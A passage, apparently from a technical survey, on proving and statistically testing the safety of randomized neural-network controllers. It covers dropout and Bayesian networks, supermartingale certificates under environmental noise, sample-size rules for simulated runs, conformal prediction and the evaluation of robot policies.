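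A standard inequality shows what these errors would mean for safety. If the distance is at most ε, then for any margin δ

Pr[unsafe command] ≤ Pr[simpler distribution comes within δ of an unsafe command] + (ε/δ)²

To keep the last term at 1%, the margin must be ten times the error. An error of 36% of the typical output would therefore require a margin of 3.6 times that output, which is too large for a useful guarantee. The proved errors also apply only at a finite set of inputs, whereas a closed-loop proof must cover whole regions. Adams and colleagues name safety-critical control as future work.

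### Sampling masks

The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of masks. The Chernoff formula requires 18,445 samples to estimate the probability of a good action in one state to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the layer has 10 units or 64. To estimate the share of masks that give a good action in every state of a cell, the verifier runs a deterministic proof for each sampled mask.

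Using such estimates in the backward recursion takes many more masks. A grid of 30,625 cells and 50 steps needs about 1.5 million estimates. For all of them to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, each needs about 90,000 masks, five times as many as before. Even then, the errors can accumulate to 50 percentage points over the 50 steps. Keeping the total error within five points takes about nine million masks per estimate. Simulating whole runs avoids this accumulation.

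### One masked pass or many

All these calculations are for a controller that acts on a single masked pass. Controllers often combine several passes.

*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) adds dropout to a simulated air traffic controller that tells aircraft to slow down, keep their speed or accelerate. For each state, the controller runs five passes at a drop rate of 0.2, counts how often they choose each action, and draws the final action from these frequencies. This gives the same action probabilities as a single pass. If one pass chooses "accelerate" with probability 0.3, the average fraction of the five passes that choose it is also 0.3.

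Their full system repeats this for five slightly disturbed copies of the state and takes a majority vote, which does change the probabilities. Suppose there are two actions and the five votes are independent. If each vote is wrong with probability 0.1, the majority is wrong with probability 0.009, but if each is wrong with probability 0.6, that rises to 0.68. Guo and colleagues test the system in simulation and offer no proof.

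Amini and colleagues average the steering commands from many passes and give a human driver more influence when the commands vary more. A verifier would have to bound both the average and the variance. If each decision uses M passes, each with a new mask, a layer of ten units has 1,024^M possible sequences of masks, so listing them becomes impractical after two or three passes.

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, bound the exact average over all masks for image classifiers. Their duality method requires weights with a limited range, which dropout has without truncation. They tested whether classifiers remain less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones when someone slightly alters the unfamiliar images. Random guessing scores 50% on their measure. For their largest dropout network, their method guaranteed a score of at least 29.5%, compared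 with 0% for plain bound propagation. The strongest attack they tried reduced the score to 67.4%. These bounds cover a single decision, not a feedback loop.

### A closed-loop proof for an adaptive controller

The nearest published result for a closed loop concerns a controller designed around its proof. Akbari, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller*, consider a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + u, where f is unknown. A dropout network learns f while the controller is running, and the command is

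u = ẋ_d − Φ − k_e·e − k_s·sgn(e)

Here x_d is the desired path and ẋ_d its rate of change, e is the distance from the path in each coordinate, and Φ is the network's current estimate of f. The last term pushes towards the path with constant strength k_s. The controller draws a new mask at regular intervals, every 0.1 seconds in the main simulation. Each mask leaves a fixed number of units on in every hidden layer, so no mask turns every unit off.

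The proof uses one function that combines the squared tracking error with the squared error in the weights. Under every mask, this function falls at a rate of at least k_e·|e|², so no sequence of masks can make it rise. This rules out the kind of alternation that carried the state from 0.1 to 1.6. The tracking error converges to zero and stays within a known limit throughout.

The proof assumes that one fixed set of ideal weights approximates f under every mask, with a known maximum error. The strength of the constant push, k_s, must exceed the sum of that error and the error from linearising the network. If some masks leave too few units to represent f well, k_s must be large, and the push then contributes more to the guarantee than the network does.

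In the simulations, the tracking error was 0.78 with dropout on throughout and 1.32 without it. The theorem depends on the weights adapting during the run and on the added push, so it does not cover a network trained beforehand and deployed with dropout on.

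## Adding environmental noise to controller randomness

Most of the bounds so far assume that the current state and the controller's chosen action fully determine the next state. Real machines are also subject to gusts, bumps and changing friction, which can matter more than the controller's randomness. In the toy loop, the random gain multiplies the state, so its effect fades as the state approaches zero. Additive noise doesn't shrink with the state, so it keeps pushing the state away from zero however good the controller is.

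From here on, the toy loop has normally distributed noise v_k with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The controller draws a new gain at every step, except in the later discussion of drawing one gain per run.

### One average over two draws

Written out in full, the one-step transition probability T from earlier is an average over both the controller's draw w and the noise v:

T(X | x) = ∫ ∫ 1[ f(x, π_w(x)) + v ∈ X ] · p(v) · p(w) dv dw

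The bracket equals 1 if the next state is in X and 0 otherwise. For a softmax policy, the integral over w becomes a sum over actions. Wicker and colleagues start from the same double average, but their random weights belong to a learned model of the physics.

Multiplying p(v) by p(w) assumes that the two draws are independent. The backward recursion also needs both to be independent of everything before the current state. This is usually reasonable, since a gust of wind can't depend on a random number inside a computer, but it can fail. A simulator that starts both random number generators from the same seed makes the draws dependent. A gust that lasts for several steps makes the noise in one step depend on the noise in the previous one, so the verifier has to add the wind speed to the state. If strong commands make a motor shake more, the noise depends on the action, and p(v) has to become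 p(v | x, u) inside the inner integral.

### Cutting off each source separately

The crudest way to bound the double average is to set a limited range for each source of randomness and count every draw outside it as a failure. Wicker and colleagues treat the noise this way, choosing a range that holds a share η of the noise in each state variable and assuming the worst value within it. With n state variables, each step of their recursion multiplies the bound by η^n.

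They set η to 0.99, and their puck has four state variables, so the factor is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961 per step. Even if every network in the posterior steers perfectly, the bound can't exceed 0.67 if reaching the goal takes 10 steps, or about 0.13 if it takes 50. Raising η to 0.9999 increases the 50-step limit to 0.98 and widens the noise range by only 51%, so 0.99 looks like a poor choice for long runs.

The published results are hard to reconcile with this factor. For the one-obstacle policy built to maximise the bound, the average among states with a positive bound works out at about 0.976, but the formula limits the bound to 0.961 for any state outside the goal. To reach that average, at least 40% of the certified states would have to lie in the goal, even if all the others were one perfect step away. This seems unlikely in a task with a 50-step horizon. The software may have applied the noise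 factor differently from the printed formula.

In the toy loop, cutting the gains and the noise separately gives a very weak guarantee. To keep the state between −1 and 1, a verifier can allow gains that multiply the state by at most 0.8 in magnitude and noise of at most 0.2 in magnitude. These ranges contain 77% of the gains and 95% of the noise, so both fall within range at a given step with probability 0.74. No other split does noticeably better. Over 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying between −1 and 1 falls to 0.2%.

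### Merging two Gaussians

Cutting off the tails of each noise source separately is too conservative, because the resulting bound allows for both sources being extreme at once and in the same direction. If the action enters the physics linearly and the sources are independent Gaussians, the verifier can combine them before cutting, since their sum is also Gaussian, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances.

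Suppose a Gaussian policy moves the next state with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the wind moves it with a standard deviation of 0.4. Cutting each off at three standard deviations gives a range of ±(0.9 + 1.2) = ±2.1, with a 0.54% chance that at least one draw falls outside its limits. Merging the two into one Gaussian gives a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. For the same 0.54% risk, the range is then ±1.39, about a third narrower.

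Alternatively, the verifier can keep the range of ±2.1 and lower the risk. The range now extends 4.2 standard deviations on each side, and a draw falls outside it with probability 0.000027. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of leaving the range at least once drops from 0.995 to 0.026.

Merging the two noise sources shrinks the range most when their spreads are similar. At a fixed number of standard deviations, the range shrinks by about 29% if the spreads are equal, but by less than 9% if one is ten times the other. With several state variables, the verifier adds covariance matrices instead of variances.

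Some BNN controllers qualify too. If only the output layer has random weights and these are independent Gaussians, the command is a sum of Gaussians weighted by the last hidden layer's outputs h_i(x), which are fixed for a given state x. Its variance is Σ σ_i²·h_i(x)², plus the variance of the bias. Half of the controllers Lechner and colleagues tested have this form. If the weights are redrawn at every step and nothing clips the command afterwards, such a controller is a Gaussian policy whose spread depends on the state. Random weights in earlier layers pass through the activation functions, so the output is no longer Gaussian.

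The toy loop's controller has the right form. From state x, the next state is Gaussian with mean 0.5x and variance 0.16x² + 0.01. From the worst safe state, just inside the limit, the next state is safe with probability 0.887. Over 20 steps, this guarantees only a 9% probability of staying safe, which is higher than the earlier 0.2% but still too low to be useful. Both calculations assume the state returns to the edge of the safe set after every step, although it normally shrinks towards zero.

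A softmax policy needs different treatment because its actions don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the policy moves the state to +1 with probability 0.88 or to −1 with probability 0.12, and the environment then adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The next state is positive with probability 0.88 × 0.977 + 0.12 × 0.023 ≈ 0.863. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give 0.823. The verifier should therefore calculate the probability separately for each action, using that action's Gaussian, and weight the results by the action probabilities.

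### Bounding an average instead

A supermartingale certificate avoids cutting off either source. It is a function V of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. For some constant c ≥ 0, it also satisfies, at every safe state x,

E[ V(x_{k+1}) | x_k = x ] ≤ V(x) + c

The expectation covers the controller's draw and the noise together. Extreme draws count in proportion to their probability, and to how far they raise V. The resulting bound is

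Pr[unsafe within N steps] ≤ V(x_0) + N·c

To prove the bound, define M_k = V(x_k) + (N − k)·c and freeze M at the first unsafe state. V rises by at most c per step on average, and the second term falls by c per step, so M is a supermartingale. It starts at V(x_0) + N·c and is at least 1 if the run becomes unsafe. The bound then follows from the maximal inequality used earlier for the noise-free toy loop.

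For the toy loop, V = x² works:

E[x_{k+1}²] = (0.5² + 0.4²)·x² + 0.1² = 0.41·x² + 0.01

The average gain contributes 0.25 of the 0.41, and the controller's randomness contributes the other 0.16. The noise contributes the 0.01, so c = 0.01. If the system starts from 0.2, the probability that it fails within 20 steps is at most 0.04 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.24.

This calculation uses only means and variances, so neither source has to be Gaussian. Independence is needed only to make the cross term between gain and noise vanish. If the two were perfectly correlated, the expectation would have an extra term of 0.08x, c would rise to 0.0127, and the bound would rise to 0.29.

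A controller that always used the mean gain would also give a figure of 0.24. Its expectation is 0.25x² + 0.01, so c is again 0.01. The simple bound does not account for the shrinking of x², so the controller's randomness does not affect it until the coefficient of x² rises above 1.

A steeper function does much better. With Gaussian draws,

E[x_{k+1}⁴] = 0.379·x⁴ + 0.0246·x² + 0.0003

and this never exceeds x⁴ by more than 0.00055. The bound for 20 steps is then below 0.013.

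A certificate can also change with the number of steps left. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) search for a separate polynomial for each step. In the toy loop, 1 − 0.99^i·(1 − x²) bounds the probability of failure with i steps left, and at i = 20 it gives 0.215.

| Method for the toy loop | Bound on failure within 20 steps from 0.2 |
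|---|---|
| Separate cuts | 0.998 |
| Merged Gaussian, worst state at every step | 0.91 |
| Certificate x² | 0.24 |
| Quadratic certificate that changes with time | 0.215 |
| Certificate x⁴ | 0.013 |

Mazouz and colleagues' method covers systems with polynomial dynamics, Gaussian noise and a deterministic controller. They estimate that using a separate polynomial for each of H steps multiplies the worst-case computation by (H + 1)³, or about 133,000 for 50 steps, so they also offer a version that uses a single function R for all steps. R must be at least γ at the starting states, at most α at unsafe states and at most 1 + α in the goal, and it must fall by at most β per step on average. They conclude that the system then reaches the goal safely within H steps with probability at least γ − α − Hβ.

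As printed, this second theorem is wrong. A system that never moves and starts outside the goal is a counterexample. R can be 1 at the start and 0 at the unsafe states, and its value never changes during a run, so γ = 1 and α = β = 0. The theorem then guarantees success with probability 1, but the system never reaches the goal. The version with one polynomial per step avoids this problem because, with no steps left, its certificate must be close to zero everywhere outside the goal. The single function R can still be used to prove that the system avoids unsafe states, provided that R also stays at or below 1 + α throughout the safe set.

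### Reaching a goal with no deadline

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, force progress by requiring a strict decrease. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a non-negative function V with these properties:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
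- outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

If such a function exists, then with probability at least p the system eventually reaches the goal without first becoming unsafe. For p = 0.95, V must rise twentyfold before the system can become unsafe, and the maximal inequality limits the chance of this to 5%. The system also can't avoid both the goal and the unsafe states forever, because a non-negative quantity can't keep losing ε on average. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves its guarantee in the same way.

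For the noisy toy loop with goal |x| ≤ 0.25 and starting state x = 0.5, V = 4x² is a certificate of this kind. V is 1 at the start and at least 4 at unsafe states, and outside the goal its expected value falls by at least 0.107 per step. The loop therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.75. On average, it takes at most ten steps to reach either the goal or an unsafe state. Using V = 16x⁴ instead raises the probability bound to 0.9375.

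### Certificates learned by neural networks

Squares and fourth powers work as V for the toy loop, but a realistic system may need a complicated function. Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and train it together with the controller, alternating between proposals and counterexamples as in the search for invariants. They demonstrated this on three reinforcement learning tasks. The method can also check a controller that someone else has trained.

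The verifier divides the states into cells and checks the expected decrease in the certificate V at the centre of each cell. The decrease must be large enough to cover every other state in the cell, so a steeper V requires a larger margin. Proving a high probability requires a steep V. For p = 0.999999, V must climb from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and if these are 0.5 apart, its slope must reach about two million somewhere between them.

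In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to output the logarithm of V. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, which reduces the required slope to about 28. They also compute tighter limits on how steep a given network can be. With both changes, they prove probabilities as high as 99.9999%. To bound the expectation, they also divide the noise into cells, multiply each cell's probability by the largest value V can take after noise from that cell, and add up the results.

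Training a certificate takes a lot of computation, so *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) reuses an existing one when the environment changes in one area. The method counts any visit to the changed area as a failure. If V is at least m throughout that area, with m ≥ 1, the system visits it with probability at most 1/m, so the new guarantee is the lower of 1 − 1/m and the old guarantee. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a warehouse with a certified success probability of 0.88, which falls to 0.70 when one room becomes unsafe. Across the paper's experiments, reusing a certificate took about a thousandth of the computation of training a new one.

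Other work treats time as continuous, with noise acting at every instant. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) introduced learned certificates for this setting in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*. Their method trains the network, then checks it. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) instead build the bounds for every cell into the training objective, so the certificate is valid once the objective reaches zero.

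Kong and colleagues compared the two methods at a success probability of 0.95. For a pendulum with two state variables, their method used 9,227 cells and took 423 seconds, while the older method used 49,306 cells and took 129 seconds. On a random-growth model whose size they could vary, the older method ran out of memory at three variables. Their method took 11 minutes with three variables, 71 minutes with four and nearly 32 hours with five. Training a controller and a certificate together for a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables took about 23 hours.

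They also offer a quicker method that checks the conditions only at randomly sampled states. With ten variables and a million samples, it took 94 seconds and gave a success probability of 0.999994. But the certificate's conditions are only known, with very high confidence, to hold outside a region with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. If they fail inside that region, the theorem no longer supports the 0.999994 figure.

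All but one of these methods assume a deterministic controller. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes an expectation over both the randomly sampled action and the random next state.

| Work | Time | Controller | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | steps | deterministic | random disturbance, bounded state space |
| Badings and colleagues | steps | deterministic | bounded |
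| Neustroev and colleagues | continuous | deterministic | Gaussian, vanishing at a resting point |
| Lutz and colleagues | steps | deterministic | bounded |
| Kong and colleagues | continuous | deterministic | Gaussian, may vary with the state |
| Pan and colleagues | steps | random | random next state |

Pan and colleagues define a value for each state by a recursion and prove that the exact solution gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. The recursion discounts later success by a factor γ per step, so the bound is very low for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the goal after exactly 100 steps gets a bound of 0.37. Failures also lower the bound twice. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.9 in a single step and otherwise fails, the 0.1 chance of failure is already missing from the 0.9 and is then subtracted again, which gives a bound of 0.99 × (0.9 −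 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

To correct for the discounting, they divide by an estimate of its effect on successful runs. Their training uses this corrected number, which they acknowledge is no longer a certified bound. With 10% noise on the actions, the policies reached the goal safely in 94% of simulated runs for a hopping robot and 80% for a running one. The paper gives a sound theorem for random policies, but it doesn't certify these results or prove anything about a particular trained controller.

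### Treating the controller's draw as noise

The restriction to deterministic controllers comes more from the definitions than from the mathematics. Žikelić and colleagues write the next state as f(x, u, ω), where ω is the disturbance. If the controller also draws a random number z at each step, the verifier can treat the pair (ω, z) as the disturbance and f(x, π(x, z), ω) as the dynamics. The theorem about V still holds, since its proof doesn't depend on where the randomness comes from. No published implementation appears to do this for a neural certificate.

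The difficulty is computing the expectation. A softmax policy adds only a sum over its actions, so three actions take about three times the computation. The action probabilities change smoothly with the state, so the check on cells still works, but its margin has to include the rate at which those probabilities change. A Gaussian policy adds one noise variable per actuator. Badings and colleagues require bounded noise, so the verifier would need an extra cell for the Gaussian's tails and would assign it the largest value of V in the bounded state space.

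For BNN controllers, dividing the draws into cells quickly becomes impractical as the number of random weights grows. Even with two cells per weight, the linear-system controller with 65 random weights would need 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, combinations. If only the output layer is random, the verifier can avoid this by merging the weights into one Gaussian per command. Otherwise, it needs a direct bound on the average of V, which a method such as BNN-DP might provide. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a learned certificate for a BNN controller in a noisy system.

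### One draw per run

Everything above assumes that the controller draws new weights at each step. If it keeps its first draw, T no longer describes the later steps, and the bounds can fail. For a toy-loop controller that redraws, the certificate x⁴ bounds the probability of failure within 20 steps at 1.3%. If the controller draws only once, about 7.2% of draws multiply the state by at least 1.084 per step, which without noise would take it from 0.2 past 1 in 20 steps. Because the noise is symmetric, at least half of these runs are still past 1 at step 20 when noise is added. At least 3.6% of all runs therefore fail, nearly three times the 1.3% bound.

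The remedy is the same as for the backward recursion: fix the weights first and average over them only at the end. This requires a certificate V(x, w) that depends on the state and the weights and satisfies, averaging over the noise alone,

E_v[ V(f(x, π_w(x)) + v, w) ] ≤ V(x, w) + c(w)

For each w, the failure probability is at most the smaller of 1 and V(x_0, w) + N·c(w). In the toy loop, 89.4% of the gains don't enlarge the state, and x² again gives a bound of 0.24 for each of them. If we count all other gains as failures, the controller's failure probability is at most 0.894 × 0.24 + 0.106 ≈ 0.32.

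*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) develops certificates for systems whose unknown parameters stay fixed during a run. It adds the parameters to the state, so that existing certificates apply, and searches for polynomial certificates automatically. Its controllers are deterministic, but a BNN's weights could take the place of the parameters, since each set of weights gives a deterministic controller.

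Their guarantee holds for every parameter value in a region, not just on average. A verifier could turn it into a bound for a BNN by multiplying it by the region's posterior probability and summing over separate regions. Their algorithm already searches for regions by splitting the parameter space. However, it handles only systems described by polynomials, and they tested it on random walks, which are much simpler than a network with ReLU activations and dozens of weights.

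### Why noise rules out staying safe for ever

Without environmental noise, the toy loop that redraws its gain stays safe for all time with high probability. With noise, that probability is zero, because a large enough value of v takes any safe state past the limit in one step, as a large enough action did under the Gaussian policy. The chance of this is smallest at x = 0, where it takes a draw of ten standard deviations and has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. If δ is the smallest chance of leaving a bounded set in one step, then

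Pr[still inside after N steps] ≤ (1 − δ)^N

and for any δ above zero this tends to zero as N grows. The same argument applies whenever unbounded noise of a fixed size acts on every state in a bounded set, and no controller can prevent it.

The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues has no deadline, but it doesn't contradict this, because a reach-avoid run has to stay safe only until it enters the goal. The theorem doesn't cover what happens afterwards, and the noisy toy loop will eventually leave its goal and fail.

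Guaranteeing that a system stays in a region forever requires noise that is bounded or that fades. Neustroev and colleagues certify that a system remains in its target set with a stated probability, but they assume a resting point inside the target where both the motion and the noise are exactly zero. This assumption suits noise proportional to the state, such as the toy loop's random gain, but not wind, which also pushes on a perfectly upright pendulum. Several of the other theorems require a state space that the system never leaves, a condition Pan and colleagues state openly. With Gaussian noise, a bounded state space can't meet that condition unless the verifier adds a rule for runs that leave it, such as counting them as failures.

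In practice, a bound often only needs to stay informative over a finite horizon. For the noisy toy loop, the bound from x² reaches 1, and so stops being informative, after 96 steps, while the bound from x⁴ takes about 1,800. At ten decisions a second, those are about ten seconds and three minutes. The loop itself will probably run safely for much longer than either.

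## Statistical guarantees from simulated runs

A statistical test needs only a simulator, whereas the proofs in the previous sections need an explicit model of the system, and most also need a small network. The tester simulates many complete runs and counts the failures. Every run gets a new starting state and new environmental noise, and the controller draws random numbers as it will in deployment. The test program runs the same control code as the machine, so the method works for any redraw schedule and for controllers that average several networks or have memory.

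### How many runs it takes

Let p be the probability that a run stays safe, and let X be 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failed one. For n independent runs and any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[observed fraction ≥ p + θ] ≤ e^{−λnθ} · (E[e^{λ(X−p)}])^n

Because X lies between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most e^{λ²/8}. Setting λ = 4θ gives the smallest bound, e^{−2nθ²}. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the observed fraction is off by more than θ with probability at most 2e^{−2nθ²}. Requiring this to be below γ gives the earlier formula, n > ln(2/γ)/(2θ²).

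For an error of 0.01, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of runs needed only from 18,445 to 26,492, whereas halving the error quadruples that number.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues advise against this formula in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. They also found that many tools use methods that are wrong more often than their stated confidence level allows. Of ten tools that let the user set the error in advance, only two used a provably sound method by default. A common mistake is to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, which makes the number of runs depend on the results.

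When failures are rare, another rule needs fewer runs. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below q once this chance falls to 0.05, which takes about 3/q clean runs. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 29,956 clean runs, while the general formula would require 184 million runs to estimate the rate to within 1 in 10,000.

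The tester has to choose the number of runs before testing starts. If the plan allows one failure, the same claim requires about 47,400 runs. Someone who plans 29,956 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 47,400 gets two chances to pass. A controller with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 per run would pass this test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Bacci and Parker's best bound for their cruise-control policy, a failure probability of at most 0.031 over seven steps, took 152 minutes to compute. Ninety-six simulated runs without a failure would give the same bound at 95% confidence, but it would apply to the average failure probability over the sampled starting states, while Bacci and Parker's bound holds even from the worst starting state.

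### Steering a simulated car

The method's main application to BNN controllers is in a driving study by Michelmore and colleagues. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a modified version of PilotNet, Nvidia's network for steering from camera images. The network receives 64 × 48 greyscale images and outputs one of a set of steering intervals. All the training images show clear weather at noon.

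They trained three versions. One has dropout in its last three layers. The other two keep the early layers fixed, and for the last four layers, one uses variational inference and the other uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

In the first test, the car starts about 10 metres before a roundabout and has to take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. Each estimate has a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, which requires 738 runs.

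| Method | Estimated safety in all weathers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.766 | widely spread trajectories |
| Variational inference | 0.91 | veering into the roundabout's centre lane |
| Dropout | 0.58 | failures in rain |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, and it scored 0.87 overall before Michelmore and colleagues added rain. Its score then fell to 0.58, as it would if a third of the runs were in rain and all of those failed. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how much rain the tester includes, and it doesn't predict safety in a place with a different climate. The researchers say their framework can also test the effect of sensor noise, but they give no separate figure for it.

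In the second test, a stationary vehicle blocks a straight road 40 metres ahead. In unfamiliar conditions, the controller trained with variational inference had an estimated safety of 0.00. Michelmore and colleagues then added a warning system based on decision confidence, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior steers close to the chosen angle. If confidence is below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the driver, and if it is below 0.6, the car brakes and prompts the driver to take over. The car also slows down if mutual information, a measure of disagreement between the sampled networks, is too high.

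These warnings raised the estimated safety to 0.90, so they prevented about nine in ten collisions. In familiar conditions, the car scored 1.00 and never asked the driver to take over. With a margin of 0.05, the true failure rate could still be up to 5%. If the score came from 738 runs without a failure, the zero-failure rule would lower that limit to 0.4%.

Since the steering is meant to be deterministic, the results are not evidence about a BNN that acts on single draws. But adding the warning system makes the car somewhat random, because it has to estimate its confidence from a sample of networks. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018), an earlier study with a different simulator, used 128 dropout passes per image and found that mutual information changed markedly up to five seconds before crashes. With 128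 passes, the formula gives a margin of 0.12 at 95% confidence, which is wider than the gap between the two warning thresholds. Two identical cars approaching the same obstacle could therefore brake at different moments. Whole-run simulation automatically accounts for this, as long as the simulated car draws its samples in the same way as the real one.

### Measuring how close each run came to failure

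Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, score each run by how far it stayed within or broke the safety limit at its worst moment. The score is negative if the run was safe and positive if it was not. Unlike a count of failures, it distinguishes a run that misses the wall by a centimetre from one that misses it by a metre. They then bound two risk measures. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level 0.9 is the score that 90% of runs do not exceed, and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average score of the worst 10%.

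They tested six controllers that steer a small racing car round a corner using 21 laser distance readings (LiDAR), running each controller 50,000 times with each of three sensor models. With the sensor model used in training, the VaR bounds were all between −0.09 and −0.04. They were all positive with the other two models, one in which five random beams failed in each run and one learned from real measurements.

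A negative VaR at level 0.9 shows only that at least 90% of runs are safe, which is much weaker than the 99.9% that Lechner and colleagues consider inadequate. A negative CVaR shows that the worst tenth of runs are safe on average, though some may still crash. With Cleaveland and colleagues' correction for limited data, a VaR bound at level 0.999 would require about 19 million runs. The zero-failure rule supports 99.9% safety after 2,995 runs without a failure. The risk measures are more useful for comparing controllers. For example, one controller looked good at lower risk levels but poor in the extreme tail, and it did badly with the learned sensor model.

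The printed CVaR bound uses β for the size of the tail, while the definition uses it for the level. The reported CVaR values are all higher than the corresponding VaR values, as they should be, so the software probably used the right version of the bound.

Cleaveland and colleagues also bound the risk under one sensor model by adding the risk under another to a measure of the distance between paired runs. The resulting VaR bounds were 12 to 21 times the directly measured risk. The theorem behind these bounds requires that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks, which is true of CVaR but not always of VaR.

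Their controllers are deterministic functions of the sensor readings. But the VaR and CVaR bounds require only independent runs, so they also hold for a random policy under any redraw schedule.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a probable upper limit on the next run's score. As Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, the tester sorts the scores of K earlier runs in increasing order and takes the one in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The next run's score is at most this value with probability at least 1 − δ. The only assumption is that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs from the same distribution satisfy this, so the method works for a random policy if each run uses new random draws.

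With 999 runs and δ = 0.001, the limit is the highest score observed. The guarantee implies that the chance of 999 safe runs followed by an unsafe one is at most 0.1%. A controller with 999 safe runs may still fail more than 0.1% of the time, because one that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 13.5% chance of producing 999 safe ones. The guarantee averages over all the sets of 999 runs that the tester might have drawn, but a manufacturer would test once and then deploy a whole fleet. The zero-failure rule is appropriate for the fleet, and it supports only a failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

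Conformal prediction can also help when the physics is unknown. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict the system's next state. They use 1,000 calibration runs to find how far the real states stray from the predictions, then add that margin to the predictions from 2,000 new starting states and check how many stay safe. Their theorem is

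Pr[safe for K steps] ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

where v is the fraction of the N starting states that pass and α is the allowed error of the prediction margins. They set α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the result is only 0.83. On the cart-pole task, their controller kept a high guaranteed probability for at least 50 steps, while the controllers they compared it with had no useful guarantee beyond 20.

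The theorem assumes that the prediction margins are reliable from every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α would fix the problem and lower the maximum only slightly.

Ma and colleagues define their policy as deterministic. Their margins already account for randomness in the physics, so they could probably account for random actions too, but a policy whose actions vary a lot would need wide margins.

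### Unknown disturbances

Sometimes an engineer knows the physics but has only recorded samples of the disturbances. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, use such samples to find a barrier function h. This function is at most 0 at every unsafe state the system could reach in one step. From every safe state and for every sampled disturbance, the next value of h is at least a fixed fraction of the present one. With m adjustable parameters and

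M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

samples, they prove with confidence 1 − δ that a run starting where h is positive stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

For 99% safety over 100 steps at 95% confidence, a function with 15 parameters would need about 358,000 sampled disturbances. Plain simulation needs 299 runs of 100 steps without a safety violation, or 29,900 disturbances. The extra samples give a guarantee that holds simultaneously from every state where h is positive.

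The paper has no separate term for a random policy, but a verifier could treat the controller's random draw as part of the disturbance if the controller makes a new draw at every step. The theorem also requires that disturbances come from a bounded set and that the next state vary continuously with them. A Gaussian policy could meet these conditions only if it is truncated. A softmax policy usually fails the continuity condition because it jumps from one action to another as its random number changes. The published examples all have polynomial dynamics.

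### Tests of robot policies that sample

Many recent robot controllers are diffusion policies or the closely related flow-matching policies. They start with a random noise vector and refine it in several steps into a short sequence of actions. These networks are far too large for the proofs described earlier, so researchers evaluate them with repeated trials, usually not many. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs each policy 50 times per task on hardware and 200 times in simulation. If every run succeeded, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5.8% on hardware and below 1.5% in simulation. Another evaluation in the survey, RoboArena, made hundreds of blind comparisons at seven institutions but reported no confidence intervals.

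*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs each policy ten times per task and reports a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a success rate near 50% and 19 points for one near 90%. These figures match the textbook normal approximation, which Budde and colleagues list as unsound. If all ten runs succeed, the approximation gives a margin of zero, but the Clopper-Pearson interval extends down to 69%.

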